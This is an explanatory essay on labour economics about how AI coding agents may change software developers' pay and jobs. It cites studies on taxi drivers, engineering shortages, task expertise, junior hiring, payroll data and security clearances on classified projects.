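Taxi drivers could withhold their work, but their earnings fell in a growing market because ride-hailing apps brought in so many competitors. *The Uberization of Software* (2026), a blog post by LSRX, argues that programmers face the same problem. New York had capped the number of taxis since 1937 by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion, but Uber and Lyft let people drive passengers in their own cars without one. Taxi and app rides together rose from about 190 million a year in 2013–2014 to about 290 million in 2019.

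LSRX cites a 2018 study by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey of Uber's arrival in American cities. The number of self-employed drivers grew by nearly 50%, while existing taxi drivers earned about 10% less than they otherwise would have. Their hours did not fall significantly, so the loss was mainly in hourly earnings. In the wage formula, supply rose more than demand did.

The price of a New York taxi medallion fell by more than 80% from its peak of about $1.3 million. That is a different kind of loss, since a medallion's price reflected the extra profit its owner could earn because the city limited competition. Reckless lending had also inflated the price.

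Programming has never had a general cap on the number of programmers, although security clearances create something similar in defence software. The time it takes to learn kept most people out, and AI has reduced that barrier without removing it. Supervising an agent that is changing a bank's payment system still takes more skill than driving a car, so pay may hold up better than it did for taxi drivers. But the taxi analogy is too optimistic about jobs, because every additional Uber ride needed a driver, whereas an agent may write an additional program with very little human help.

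### Engineering shortages

Demand for a skill can also grow faster than supply. In the 1950s, American employers complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in 1959 that such a shortage can persist because pay takes time to adjust. When demand rises, employers find they can't fill vacancies at the usual salary. They raise their offers, but slowly, partly because they need time to learn what others are paying. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the vacancies remain even though pay is rising.

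Higher pay attracts students, but they take years to qualify. Richard Freeman's cobweb model, which he applied to engineers in 1976, shows how this delay can produce booms and busts. Suppose demand for engineers rises permanently by 20% and a degree takes four years. Suppose also that each 1% rise in pay leads to 0.8% more engineers four years later, and each 1% increase in the number of engineers lowers pay by 1%. At first there are no extra engineers, so pay rises by 20%. Four years later there are 16% more engineers, which leaves pay only 4% above its original level. The lower pay attracts fewer students, and after another four years pay is 17% above its original level.

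The swings gradually shrink, and pay settles about 11% above where it began, as the wage formula predicts. If students responded to pay more strongly than employers did, the swings would grow instead. Real swings are usually milder, because students can look ahead and each year's graduates are only a small part of the workforce. The effect is strongest for starting salaries, which were Freeman's main interest.

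The same thing could happen to programmers. If students avoid computer science in 2026 because they hear that graduates can't find jobs, there will be fewer new developers in 2030, and those who qualify may do well. But engineers in the 1950s did not have to compete with a technology that could learn much of their job while the next group was still at university. Coding agents could fill the gap before the shortage raises pay much.

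### When pay depends on more than scarcity

Companies often share their profits with employees, so pay depends on the employer's success as well as on scarcity. A developer could earn more for the same work by moving from a struggling retailer to a profitable software company. *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline and colleagues, tested this by comparing firms that won a valuable patent with similar firms whose applications were initially turned down. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a patent brought in. But pay for new hires barely changed, and the gains went mostly to established, better-paid employees, whom the firm would have found hardest to replace. So even when a valuable product creates extra money to share, scarcity helps determine which employees get it.

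Bargaining power is a more serious challenge to the idea that pay follows scarcity, though it sometimes comes from scarcity itself. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research by David Autor and colleagues on the American labour market after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. People became more willing to quit for a better offer, and pay rose most for low-paid workers.

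However, employers can hold pay down even when skills are scarce. In the 2000s, several technology companies, including Apple and Google, agreed not to recruit each other's staff. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of the workers. The engineers were hard to replace, but with fewer outside offers they had less leverage to ask for higher pay. Governments can also push pay up. New York set a minimum rate for app drivers after a study found that half of them earned no more than $14.25 an hour after expenses. Both cases contradict the simple formula, which assumes that employers compete freely and pay can move to any level.

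Many companies also pay more than it takes to attract applicants, because they want to keep the staff they have. Suppose replacing a developer costs $100,000, including the time a newcomer takes to understand the code. If a $10,000 pay rise lowers the developer's chance of leaving each year from 20% to 8%, it saves the company an average of $12,000 a year in replacement costs. The rise is therefore worth paying even if equally talented people would do the job for less.

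This contradicts the formula in the short run, since a surplus of applicants does not bring pay down. It also means that a company that needs fewer developers is likely to reduce hiring before it cuts salaries. Pay can therefore stay stable while demand falls sharply, and unemployed developers can struggle while those with jobs notice little change. Over several years, as people leave and companies set salaries for their replacements, the surplus should affect pay more.

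The enormous offers that some AI researchers have received since 2025 look even more like pay following value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Such sums can make commercial sense, because if a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that computing 2% more efficient saves $200 million a year.

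But if 10,000 people could make the improvement, the company would pay far less for it, even though it would be worth just as much. Suppose only one researcher can make it, and the work is worth $300 million to one company and $200 million to its closest rival. The rival will bid up to $200 million, so the first company has to pay at least that much. With no rival, it might get the same work for a small fraction of the price. The most a company will pay is what the work is worth to it, and competition for somebody who has no close substitute pushes pay towards that limit. These offers are consistent with the scarcity account, but they also show that an average for "software developers" combines people in very different markets.

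### Software pay since 2022

Official US figures show that developers' pay has risen since ChatGPT came out, but not by much. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys from May 2022 and May 2025. The 2022 average for all occupations comes from the Bureau's *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

| Annual pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
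|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: lowest-paid tenth earned less than | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% |
| Developers: median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% |
| Developers: highest-paid tenth earned more than | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% |
| All occupations: average | $61,900 | $69,770 | +13% |

Consumer prices rose by about 10% over the same three years, so the median developer's pay fell by about 3% in real terms. More than half of the dollar increase came in the first year. The median reached $132,270 in 2023, according to My Next Move's *Local Salary Info for Software Developers*, and then rose by less than 1% the next year. The median developer still earns 2.7 times the median for all workers.

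Average pay looks somewhat better than median pay. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, puts average developer pay in 2025 at about $148,000. If that figure comes from the same survey, the average has risen by 11% since 2022, slightly more than prices. When the average grows faster than the median, people near the top have usually gained most.

The same surveys show that the number of developers grew by 10% over these three years. If employment rises while real pay falls, the wage formula implies that supply grew more than demand, whatever the elasticities. If both elasticities were 1, demand would have risen by 7% and supply by 13%.

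AI is probably not the main reason. Coding agents had only just appeared by May 2025, and the comparison starts near the peak of the pandemic hiring boom, when employers were paying unusually well. Pay also rose fastest at the bottom, where it would probably have fallen if AI had already brought in many low-paid newcomers. Companies may have raised starting salaries, or they may have hired fewer beginners, which would push up the bottom of the range even if nobody got a raise.

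These figures would also be slow to show a sudden change, like the job counts from the same survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out bonuses that are not tied to production, so the figures omit some of the industry's most generous rewards.

Data by industry are more favourable. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis found that average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen by 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% across the country. The industry was also losing jobs, so the people who remained seem to have done well.

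Part of this could reflect a change in the mix of staff rather than raises. Suppose a firm has 50 juniors on $80,000 and 50 seniors on $180,000. If 15 juniors leave and the firm hires 10 more seniors, its staff shrinks by 5% and its average pay rises by 10%, although nobody has had a raise. The figures for computer systems design also include managers and salespeople.

Davis then compared 205 occupations and found no overall relationship between exposure to AI and pay growth since 2022. But in occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, pay grew more slowly the more exposed the work was to AI. Where experienced workers earn much more, greater exposure was probably associated with slightly faster pay growth. Though these differences are only two or three tenths of a percentage point, they fit the scarcity account, because experience takes years to acquire.

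Job advertisements show a similar pattern. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) describes an Indeed Hiring Lab study in which advertised pay in the US occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 46% between the start of 2021 and 2026, compared with 25% in the least exposed occupations, such as nursing and cleaning.

Much of that gap reflects employers' shift toward senior workers. In the most exposed occupations, senior jobs rose from 22% to 47% of advertisements, while entry-level jobs fell from 29% to 10%. Indeed's economists estimate that exposed jobs have gained a pay premium of about 5.7% since ChatGPT came out, or 2.4% after accounting for seniority. Even the smaller premium is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already lowering pay for the work it can do.

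Falling demand has not reduced advertised pay either. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied job advertisements from American public companies. They measured a company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price had moved with weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hundreds of AI models. In the six months after Anthropic released a more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure. Advertised pay was 0.6% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

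If demand fell and supply stayed the same, pay should have fallen according to the formula. Employers may have been reluctant to lower salaries, as the retention argument predicts. The drop was also mainly in advertisements for non-senior jobs, which alone would raise the average advertised salary. Pay for a given job could therefore have fallen without this appearing in the results. The study covers all occupations, and its estimates for technology and telecoms companies were small and statistically insignificant, so it is weak evidence about programmers.

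More recent figures suggest that technology pay picked up in 2026. It grew by 6.9% in the year to the second quarter, faster than in any other sector, according to figures from the pay-data company Payscale reported by CIO Dive. Consumer prices rose by 4.2% in the year to May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the real increase was between 2% and 3%. The increase is also relevant to Rachitsky's finding that technology companies were advertising more engineering jobs but hiring fewer people. If engineers had become harder to recruit, Arrow and Capron's theory would predict rising pay, whereas speculative advertisements would give employers no reason to offer more.

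Payscale's narrower explanation, however, is that large premiums for some specialised jobs are pulling up the average as companies reorganise around AI. China has a similar divide. Caixin's *稳就业｜AI时代，程序员转型进行时* (2026) reports that software and algorithm jobs in newer technologies pay an average of 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times as much as traditional programming jobs, which implies about 285,000 yuan for the traditional jobs. This gap shows how far a rising average could be from the pay of a programmer without the skills employers are currently competing for. But the figures compare different jobs at one moment, so they don't show whether ordinary programmers are earning less than before.

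## Which software skills become scarcer and which become common

AI can make one software skill scarcer and another more common, depending on which part of the job it takes over, so average pay across the profession hides much of the change. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that pay tends to rise and employment to fall when machines take over a job's easier tasks, and that the reverse tends to happen when they take over its most expert tasks. Coding agents do some of both, because writing routine code is easy work for a senior developer but the main skill of a junior one. So far senior developers seem to be doing better than beginners, who are finding it harder to get hired, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

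### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks used to spend much of their time on routine record-keeping, which computers took over after 1980. Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | US workers, 1980 | US workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

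Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic and left clerks with the harder problems, such as accounts that don't match. Clerks who could only do the simple parts no longer qualified for the job. In stockrooms, computers took over tracking and pricing, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, and because almost anyone can do that, many more people could compete for the job.

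In their theory, Autor and Thompson assume that people who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. They also assume that a job's tasks can't be divided among workers, so each worker has to be able to do everything that machines don't. For example, professors file their own travel expenses because only they know why they spent the money.

Suppose 1,000 people work as developers. Of these, 300 can design a system, and the other 700 can only write code from somebody else's design. If agents take over the coding, only the 300 qualify for the remaining design work, so the supply of workers in the wage formula falls. If agents take over the design instead, all 1,000 still qualify to write code, and outsiders who can code may join them, which would raise the supply.

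To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is by the vocabulary used in official job descriptions, assuming that describing expert tasks takes words that are rare and belong to a particular field. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it usually turns up in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't count because people use it about almost anything. They then compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in 1977 with those listed in 2018.

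| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

When an occupation gains tasks, its pay and employment both rise, as expected when demand for the work grows. When it requires more expertise, pay rises but employment falls, which suggests that fewer people qualify. Autor and Thompson estimate that a one standard deviation increase in expertise is associated with 18% higher pay, but few occupations change by nearly that much in a decade.

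The pattern has many exceptions. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that remains after controlling for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting jobs may have been lost because companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand is elastic, and the Jevons argument depends on the same uncertain assumption about software.

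The theory also applies only if some tasks remain for people. The model did not predict the collapse in employment among telephone operators and three other occupations, probably because machines or foreign competitors took over nearly all of their work.

Some early evidence suggests that AI follows the same pattern. Steele and Cruz cite Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, pay grew slightly faster in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

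### Which tasks coding agents take over

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply this to software engineers. For senior engineers, AI takes over boilerplate code, syntax lookup and routine debugging, which leaves more time for design and difficult problems, so their pay should rise. Junior engineers are valuable mainly because they can write working code, which AI now does faster and more cheaply, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall. They think entry-level employment could rise, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

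**Writing code** is the clearest case of a skill becoming common. The programming languages a developer knew used to determine which projects they could take on. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) draws on a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which one weak component can limit the value of a project. A web developer who needed a small part written in an unfamiliar language might once have had to find a specialist or give up, but an agent may now write that part well enough.

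Whether skill at **specifying** what software should do stays scarce depends on the program. A physiotherapist who wants an appointment reminder knows the requirements better than any developer, and can now have an agent build it, try each version and ask for changes. For small tools, developers may also lose some of their advantage in specifying. A bank's payment system is harder to specify because several departments want incompatible things and a mistake can affect millions of customers. People who can settle those conflicts and foresee what will go wrong should stay scarce for longer.

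**Reviewing** is in greater demand because there is more code to check, but agents can also do the routine reviewing, as they did at the company that doubled its output with AI. The remaining human reviewers need enough experience to recognise a bad design that passes every test, but a company may not need many people with that experience.

**Running systems** is also easier to automate in some parts than in others. Watching for known warning signs is relatively easy, as OpenAI found with its training runs. Finding out why a 15-year-old billing system fails on the last day of some months is much harder if nobody wrote down the explanation. An engineer who has repaired that system for years is hard to replace with an agent or another engineer.

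In all four tasks, the skills becoming common are mostly those that people can learn from manuals, textbooks and published code. Economists call this codified knowledge, as opposed to tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. But Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI can learn from examples without anybody writing down the rules, so it can acquire some tacit knowledge too. In chess and Go, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone for a while, but computers eventually improved so much that the human partner no longer helped.

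*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* cites a prediction by Ide and Talamàs that the least knowledgeable people will gain most from AI that only assists them, and the most knowledgeable from AI that works on its own. If they are right, the move from autocomplete to coding agents should favour senior developers.

### Programmers and developers

The United States has long counted "computer programmers" and "software developers" as separate occupations. Programmers mainly turn a design into working code, while developers also decide how a system should work. If coding skill without design skill is losing value, programmers should have done worse than developers. The rounded figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

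| | Jobs, 2010 | Jobs, 2024 | Median pay, 2010 | Median pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 360,000 | 120,000 | $71,000 | $99,000 |
| Software developers | 910,000 | 1,690,000 | $91,000 | $133,000 |

Two thirds of the programming jobs disappeared, while the number of developers nearly doubled. Adjusted for the roughly 44% rise in consumer prices over the period, programmers' pay fell slightly and developers' pay rose slightly. Employers came to prefer people who could do more than write code, and most of this shift happened before coding agents existed.

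The figures fit Autor and Thompson's theory less well. In their theory, changes in expertise push pay and employment in opposite directions, but in these figures both fell for programmers and rose for developers. This looks more like a shift in demand from one occupation to the other. Offshoring probably contributed, since a job that starts from a finished design is easier to send abroad.

Some of the shift also comes from changes in job titles. If a company renames its best-paid programmers "developers", the number of programmers and their average pay both fall, even though everyone is doing the same work. The split is therefore reasonable evidence that coding alone has become less marketable, but a poor measure of how much.

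Measures of AI exposure can group together occupations with different employment trends. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) places both programmers and developers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, even though their employment had been moving in opposite directions for years.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers of different ages using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

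Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

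In slides for a January conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. Among home health aides, whose work AI can do little of, employment has grown most in the youngest group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

Software jobs don't account for most of the 19% gap, though. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, their estimate for the most exposed fifth barely changed. A slump confined to technology companies is therefore a less likely explanation, and the gap provides little evidence about whether coding agents in particular are reducing junior hiring.

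The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. For each standard deviation increase in how often users in an occupation handed over tasks, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest. Where users more often worked with the model, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

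Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and that employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant after an adjustment for education.

### Why the payroll gap is disputed

Fortune (2026) reports that critics have attributed the gap to interest rates, over-hiring in technology, remote work and pandemic disruption. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate. But the sensitivity measure is based on pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

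Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive and do not establish that AI caused the gap. They give three main reasons for caution:

- **Earlier trends.** Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Measured from its peak in mid-2020, their position relative to the least exposed has worsened by about 30 percentage points, of which 13 only reversed the boom. The other 17 points came after November 2022, when exposed occupations were back at about their pre-pandemic position.
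- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the estimated effect on the most exposed fifth, from 18% to 9%, and in the main sample it falls to 6% and is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is best at the things people learn at university.
- **National surveys.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

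The third problem is less serious for software than for the economy as a whole, because most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure, although base salaries leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at many technology companies. For a time after ChatGPT came out, the youngest developers' salaries grew somewhat faster than older developers' salaries, possibly because companies cut back most on their lowest-paid junior positions.

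Autor and Thompson predicted almost the opposite for junior engineers, with lower pay and possibly more jobs. Salaries may just be slow to fall. Employers may also have expected more from the people they hired after AI took over the basic coding, rather than making junior jobs easier to get.

### A higher bar for beginners

Job advertisements support that second explanation. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied nearly all online vacancies for software developers in the United States. They classed vacancies requiring up to three years of experience as junior and those requiring four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT came out, junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. The decline was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

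Employers also began asking for more experience in advertisements with the same job title. In the remaining junior vacancies, they put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialist AI skills. Graduates who respond to the slump by learning to build neural networks may therefore not improve their chances of getting these jobs.

The higher requirements make the 14–15% figure harder to interpret. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior vacancies, and 8 of the junior ones start asking for a fourth year of experience, so they count as senior. There are now 92 junior vacancies and 108 senior ones, a 15% fall in junior vacancies relative to senior ones. Beginners have fewer jobs to apply for, but employers are still looking for 200 developers.

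The timing also makes it doubtful that AI explains all of the decline. Westby and colleagues report that the shift was visible almost immediately after November 2022, when few companies had had time to reorganise around a chatbot and software hiring was already in a deep slump. They cite earlier research showing that employers ask for more experience when workers are plentiful and relax their requirements when workers are scarce. Mechanical engineering had no comparable hiring boom and slump, so it is an imperfect comparison. A better test will come as software vacancies recover. If employers don't relax their requirements then, AI becomes a more convincing explanation.

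### Software built by people who are not programmers

Even if cheap code leads to a lot of new software, people outside the profession may write much of it. Stephan Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, argues that shop owners and teachers will build their own software. A teacher who writes a seating-plan program adds to the total amount of software, as the Jevons argument predicts, but creates no work for a developer.

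Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that these hopes failed. COBOL used English words partly so that managers could read it, and the designers of SQL hoped that accountants and engineers would query databases with it themselves. Both became tools mainly for specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficult part was always deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, rather than the notation, and they argue the same about software work today.

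This history is weaker evidence against Schmidt's view than it seems, because the old languages required users to learn exact rules, whereas an agent accepts a vague request, asks questions and fixes its own errors. Spreadsheets are also a large exception. Millions of people who don't call themselves programmers use them to build budgets, timetables and stock lists, some of them very complicated. But the number of professional programmers kept growing too, so even if Schmidt is right about who builds small programs, developers won't necessarily lose work.

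The two sides probably differ most on maintenance. Suppose a florist uses an agent to build an online ordering system. It works until two customers buy the last bouquet at the same moment, or until the payment company changes its software. If the agent can find and fix the problem, the florist never needs a developer. If it can't, the florist may give up on the system or pay somebody to repair it. Paying for the repair would mean the amateur program had created professional work.

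Researchers could settle the dispute by following several thousand small businesses for a few years and recording who built each new program, what it replaced, whether the business still used it a year later and who had fixed it in the meantime. Schmidt would be right if most programs lasted without professional help and spending on developers stayed flat. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if owners abandoned their programs or hired developers to maintain them. Counts of new apps can't settle the dispute because they don't show what the author does for a living or whether anyone maintains the app.

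The effect on developers also depends on what the florist used before. A program that replaces a paper notebook takes no work from anyone, but one that replaces a $50-a-month software subscription reduces the vendor's income and may eventually reduce its need for developers.

### Where future senior developers come from

Senior developers usually start as junior ones, so a fall in junior hiring could slowly make senior skills scarcer. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior developers, of whom 40 retire each year. It hires 50 juniors a year, and five years later 40 of them have become senior and 10 have left. If companies cut junior hiring by a fifth, the number of senior developers holds steady for five years. After that, only 32 people a year reach senior level, so the total falls by 8 a year.

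The number of seniors doesn't change for the first five years after the cut. It then falls by 8 a year, reaching 920 in year 15. If demand for seniors stayed the same and both elasticities in the wage formula were 1, their pay would then be about 4% higher. It would be about 8% higher if better pay attracted no additional seniors. Both increases are modest, and a large shortage would require a deeper cut in junior hiring or growing demand for senior work.

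A single company has little reason to prevent this. If it spends two years training a junior who then leaves for a competitor, the competitor gets most of the benefit. Every company would prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, but as Autor and Thompson point out, they can't all do that.

AI makes it harder for beginners to make up for this by accepting lower pay while they learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models experts who can give routine tasks to a machine or a novice. A sufficiently skilled expert prefers the machine even if the novice works for free, because the machine's extra productivity is worth more than the wages saved. Pay can't fall below zero in the model, so novices can't make a better offer. The best experts, from whom novices could learn most, therefore have the strongest reason to automate.

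Autor and Thompson are more optimistic. They expect training arrangements like medical residencies and flight simulators to develop wherever experienced workers are valuable enough. Some of these arrangements require learners to pay, which gets around the limit in Ide's model. Training may be easier to provide in software than in medicine, because students can practise on a copy of a real system without endangering anyone. Autor and Thompson also cite a study of customer service in which AI tools helped new staff become proficient faster.

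How much this matters depends on what agents can do by the time a shortage would appear. If they still can't design large systems or diagnose unfamiliar failures in 2040, companies that stopped hiring juniors in the 2020s will probably regret it. If agents learn to do that work within a few years, there will be fewer senior developers but also less need for them, and the experience people gained in those years may no longer be scarce.

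## Software that is kept secret

Secrecy can protect the pay of people who work on software, because it keeps newcomers out, but it also leaves less room for cheaper code to create jobs. The Jevons argument assumes an open market, in which costs fall, customers respond and more people come in to do the extra work. Three questions help to show whether a particular kind of software fits that description:

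1. Does AI lower the cost of making it?
2. Can new buyers respond to the lower price?
3. Can new workers enter?

The answer to all three questions is probably yes for the scrap-tracking program that a small manufacturer might commission. For secret software, at least one answer is usually "no" or "not much", and which one depends on why the software is secret. Governments classify systems to protect national security. Companies keep code private because it is their property, and trading firms hide their strategies because a strategy earns little once rivals have it.

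### Clearances

In the United States, anyone who works on a classified system needs a security clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information. They should also have a "need to know" the specific material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*.

Many people have security clearances, but people who have both a clearance and the right skills are scarce. ClearanceJobs (2022), a jobs board for cleared workers, reports that 4.2 million people were eligible in 2019, of whom 1.3 million had a Top Secret clearance. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones, 2026) gives a newer total of 3.7 million for late 2023, which is more than twice the number of software developers in the country. But many clearance holders are soldiers and officials who don't write software, and the totals don't show how many are developers.

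Clearing new workers takes a long time. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. The background investigation for Top Secret takes 97 days, and officials then take another 126 to reach a decision.

Government-wide figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones. The targets are 75 and 40 days. The high-risk figure was 205 days a quarter earlier, so waits may be getting shorter.

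Longer trends are hard to judge because the older data are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked were inaccurate. Much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait for a clearance.

About 80% of people undergoing vetting can start work before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. A new developer may still spend months on unclassified tasks before being allowed to see secrets.

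### What a clearance adds to pay

The wait for a security clearance gives employers a reason to pay more for developers who already have one. Suppose a contractor hires an uncleared developer at $160,000 a year, and the developer can do nothing useful until a Top Secret clearance arrives 243 days later. The contractor spends about $107,000 on salary during the wait. If developers typically stay for three years, the contractor could pay a cleared one up to $35,500 more a year before the extra pay exceeded that amount. The limit would be lower if the new hire could do other work while waiting, and higher if the delay made the company lose a contract.

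There is no good measurement of the actual premium. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth*, an article from another jobs board, acknowledges that federal wage data do not isolate it. The main source is a survey of cleared workers, ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026). Average pay in 2025 was $107,439 for people with a Secret clearance, $126,839 for Top Secret, and $139,261 for Top Secret with access to intelligence sources.

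These figures cannot show what the clearance itself is worth, because respondents reported their own pay and there was no comparison group without clearances. People with higher clearances may also have more experience, rarer skills or jobs in Washington, where living costs are high. Cleared IT workers with at least ten years' experience averaged $147,300, almost exactly the average Lemire gives for all American developers. "IT" covers many jobs besides development, but the comparison gives no sign of a large premium for software skills.

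Older evidence is mixed. Nextgov's *Survey* (2006) describes a survey in which just over half of contractors said they were paying a premium of 5–25%, or offering other benefits, to get cleared staff. RAND's *How Veterans Fare in the Civilian Labor Market* (2022) compared the earnings of more than a million people who left the enlisted ranks between 2002 and 2010. Intelligence and IT specialists generally earned the most in their first civilian year. But Navy cryptologic technicians, whose work requires a high clearance, earned $36,441, slightly less than the Navy's electricians. Cleared developers probably earn a premium, since employers have a good reason to pay one, but its size is unknown.

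A clearance requirement would change the result of the earlier wage example. In that example, demand for developers rose by 20%, but an influx of newcomers pushed pay down by 15%, and employment rose by 35%. If clearances instead keep out all the newcomers and reduce the elasticity of supply to 0.2, pay rises by 17% and employment by only 3%.

Getting a clearance takes months, but a cleared developer can leave for an ordinary software company at any time. If AI reduced demand for classified work, pay for that work would therefore not fall far below what the same people could earn elsewhere. It could fall further if the market for ordinary developers also weakened.

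### One buyer with a budget

A lower price cannot attract new customers for a missile-warning system. Only one government and a few of its allies could buy it, and that government decides in advance how much to spend.

If an agency has a fixed $100 million for software and the price of each program halves, it can buy twice as many. Its spending stays the same, so its demand elasticity is 1. By the Hicks–Marshall rule, developers as a group then gain only if AI is a poor substitute for them, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. If the agency needs only one system, its demand elasticity is close to 0, and the saving goes to something else or back to the Treasury.

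Reuse further limits demand for new software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes new Pentagon rules that encourage its departments to share software. Sharing is a sensible way to save money, but it lets one program serve several offices that might each have commissioned their own.

The budget can also limit pay directly. ClearanceJobs found that fixed contract rates were one of the most common explanations among cleared workers who got no raise in 2025. A contractor who has agreed to supply developers at a set hourly rate cannot easily pass the cost of a raise on to the government, even if those developers are hard to replace.

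Demand for classified software may still be elastic. Military and intelligence agencies may have long lists of programs they could never afford, and Congress could move money from ships and aircraft into software. Spending could rise a great deal if officials respond to cheaper code by asking for bigger software budgets, but that would be a political decision and could take years. There are no published figures on how these agencies' software purchases respond to price, so the case for weak job growth here is based on reasoning about how budgets work.

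### AI on classified networks

Cost has changed more than any other obstacle. Classified systems run on networks isolated from the public internet, so someone has to install an approved coding agent inside the network before developers can use one.

Approval is slow even for unclassified work. In June 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would soon be available on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

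An approved tool can also be much less useful than the commercial version. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Other programs could not connect to GenAI.mil, and the official could not build agents there or use it inside an inbox. This is one person's impression of office work on an unclassified platform, but even a difference several times smaller than twelvefold would matter.

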